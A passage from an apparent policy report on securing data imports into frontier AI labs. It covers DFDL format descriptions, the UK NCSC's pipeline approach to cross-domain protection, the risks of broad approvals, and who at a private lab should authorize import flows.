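If an existing array format isn't suitable, perhaps because the lab wants to keep timestamps and sensor names with the measurements, the lab could write a DFDL description for the Daffodil parser. DFDL extends XML Schema, a standard way to describe a document's structure, with details of how each field appears in the file.

Suppose each robot reading has an eight-byte timestamp and 20 joint angles of four bytes each. Each reading takes 88 bytes, so a file with 1,000 readings must be exactly 88,000 bytes long. The description gives the order, type and size of the fields, and can limit each angle to the range the joint can reach. Daffodil checks the file against the description. The laboratory has already tested the parser, so reviewers need to examine only the new description, which may be a page or two long.

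US practice allows for this, since Adam mentions new schemas as a way to reuse existing products. But a new description can create a new weakness. A careless author could describe a whole file as one field containing any bytes, and a guard using that description would accept any file, including a pickle or a program. An unusual description might also exercise a part of the parser that the laboratory never tested.

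The site should therefore require that every field in a description have a maximum length, that fields of unrestricted bytes get special approval, and that authors use only the DFDL features the laboratory tested. A program can enforce these rules before a person reads the description. The reviewers should then test the description on a large set of valid and deliberately damaged files.

DFDL 1.0 can't describe data nested to an unlimited depth or follow pointers to other parts of a file. Parquet relies on such pointers, so the site would still have to unpack Parquet files on the low side. Daffodil also turns each field into a named value, which takes too much computing for a trillion weights. Daffodil is better suited to headers and small structured records, and a simpler verifier can check the large arrays.

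None of this helps with kernel version 2.4, whose format has not changed.

### The UK's pipeline approach

In spring 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a new approach that could also reduce the number of approvals. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross-domain protection as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in a data flow from end to end, not just a single appliance between two networks. Digital Watch reports that designers should start from the flows they need, the connections between systems and the likely threats.

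The agency says the guidance suits any organization that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from a compromise, a description that fits developers of frontier AI models well. The guidance assumes attackers who can find or buy exploits for unknown flaws and combine several of them.

Splitting protection into a pipeline of separate functions makes it easier to approve changes one function at a time. Suppose a site has separate stages for extracting text, verifying it, screening its content and releasing it. If the site replaces the extraction program, the verifier must still accept only well-formed text, so the verifier can keep its existing approval. The guidance covers how to design these systems, so a lab would have to write its own rules about which changes need a new approval.

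Those rules must account for how one stage affects another. The tarpit experiments showed that a change as small as an added period can decide whether a page passes a content filter, and a new extraction program could make such a change by accident. The site would need to retest its content filters after replacing the extraction program, even though the filters had not changed.

The UK approach is also unfinished. *Cyber security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that six new design principles replace the old ones for new end-to-end systems, but that template patterns for data transfer are still to come. The agency is withdrawing the older import pattern, the source of vendors' phrase "transform and verify", before publishing all the replacements. *Cross domain*, an event notice from the British technology trade association techUK, invited companies to an October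 2026 session to help shape the next stages.

According to Digital Watch, the older principles will also remain part of the agency's assurance scheme in the medium term. A lab can adopt the new design approach now, but vendors may keep presenting evidence based on the old principles for some time. Transform and verify still works for the same technical reasons, so the withdrawal of the import pattern is no reason to abandon it.

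### When a broad approval hides a new risk

Broad approvals save work because nobody has to decide on each import separately, but critics can fairly object that this is how new risks enter. A lab might approve a pipeline in January for a few hundred well-known packages. By June, the same pipeline could be carrying thousands, some from maintainers nobody at the lab has heard of. Every package would have passed the checks, but the official who signed the approval would have expected a much smaller flow.

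Separate approvals can also miss a danger that arises only when two imports are combined, such as a program hidden in a checkpoint's weights and the routine that extracts it. If different people approve checkpoints and software, each group sees only one of the two parts, which looks harmless on its own.

The site can take the usual measures of keeping logs, examining samples and making approvals expire. These help with some risks more than others.

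A useful log records each item's hash and source, the versions of the filters and format descriptions used to check it, and the approval that covered it. Software can use the log to compare the current flow each month with the one the official approved, including new sources, new file types, volumes and rejections. The official can also set limits in advance. An approval might cover up to 500 new packages a month from listed publishers, and the guard would hold anything beyond that until someone extended the limit.

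Sampling shows whether the checks on individual packages are working, but it can't replace them. If the site imports 10,000 packages a year and a configuration error lets 1% of them skip the second build, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that skipped it. But if a single package among the 10,000 is malicious, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including it, and the reviewer might still miss the malicious code.

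Automatic expiry forces someone to reconsider a flow even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. The three-year maximum in the US rules is too long for outside software, because attackers took over Trivy's releases within weeks of their first intrusion. A lab might reasonably choose 90 days for sources of code and a year for plain text. With 40 flows on a 90-day schedule, the official would have about 160 renewals a year, or three a week, which leaves time to read them.

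The renewal memo for a US military data flow confirms that the security settings have not changed. An AI lab would learn more from a memo that lists what has changed since the last approval. The lab should also decide in advance what happens if a renewal is late. Blocking new imports is sensible, but software already in use should keep running, and urgent security fixes need another route.

One group should review all the import paths together, perhaps every quarter, to catch dangers that involve several flows. The department-wide committee in the US system similarly considers the effect on all connected networks.

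With these measures, broad approval is reasonable for text, where the format rules are strict and the site can remove bad documents later. For code, a log may only help the site work out what happened after the damage, because a malicious kernel can alter a model in a single run. For enclaves that hold the most valuable weights, a person should still approve each release, even if a pipeline has prepared all the evidence.

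### Who could authorize flows at a private lab

The Security Level 5 draft gives this authority to an officer of the company that runs the site. This is practical because the officer can refuse a flow, pay for better checks and answer to the company's directors. But the company loses money when an import is late, so the officer will be under pressure to approve imports quickly. If 100,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, a training run that stops to wait for a software library wastes $4.8 million a day.

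The lab can reduce this pressure by dividing the work as the US military does. The research team would state why it needs the flow, and security engineers who do not report to that team would test it. An officer outside the research organization would then accept or refuse the risk. Someone else should control the guard's rules, so that no one can both approve a flow and open it.

Private operators of factories and power stations already have a comparable model in NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which calls for a business case for each new connection. The business case states how much risk the operator will tolerate and names a senior person who owns that risk. An AI lab could write the same kind of document for each import flow and add an expiry date.

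A company officer can accept risk for the company but has no obvious right to accept it for people outside, who may bear much of the harm if attackers steal or sabotage a powerful model through a badly approved flow. In the US military, the official responsible for a system cannot make the final decision alone, because a bad decision can also harm others. A private lab has no equivalent of the military's department-wide committee.

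Private companies can't readily use the military's process to fill the gap. The 2015 instruction covers contractors' systems that exchange data with military systems across security domains, but not a company's private import path. The Army's policy gives an address on a classified network for the baseline list, so most companies can't consult it. Owl Cyber Defense says a sponsoring agency often pays for the laboratory assessment, and a private AI lab would need to find such a sponsor. NIST says the more advanced kinds of cross-domain filtering are generally unavailable in ordinary commercial products. An AI lab may therefore have to write some of its own filters and find someone competent to test them.

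Section 6601 of the US defense act for fiscal 2026 directs NSA to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from sophisticated attackers. Section 6603 concerns how intelligence agencies apply their AI policies to publicly available models. Neither section creates an official to approve data flows at private labs. But NSA runs the national cross-domain office, so its Section 6601 guidance would be a natural place to explain which tests a private site should require and which changes should call for retesting.

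For now, the best arrangement is probably to have a company officer sign the approvals and an outside assessor who can inspect them. The assessor should be able to read the logs, send test files through the guard and report directly to the company's board. This would make it harder for a company to approve a dangerous flow just to avoid delaying a training run, though the public would still have no say in whether to accept the risk.
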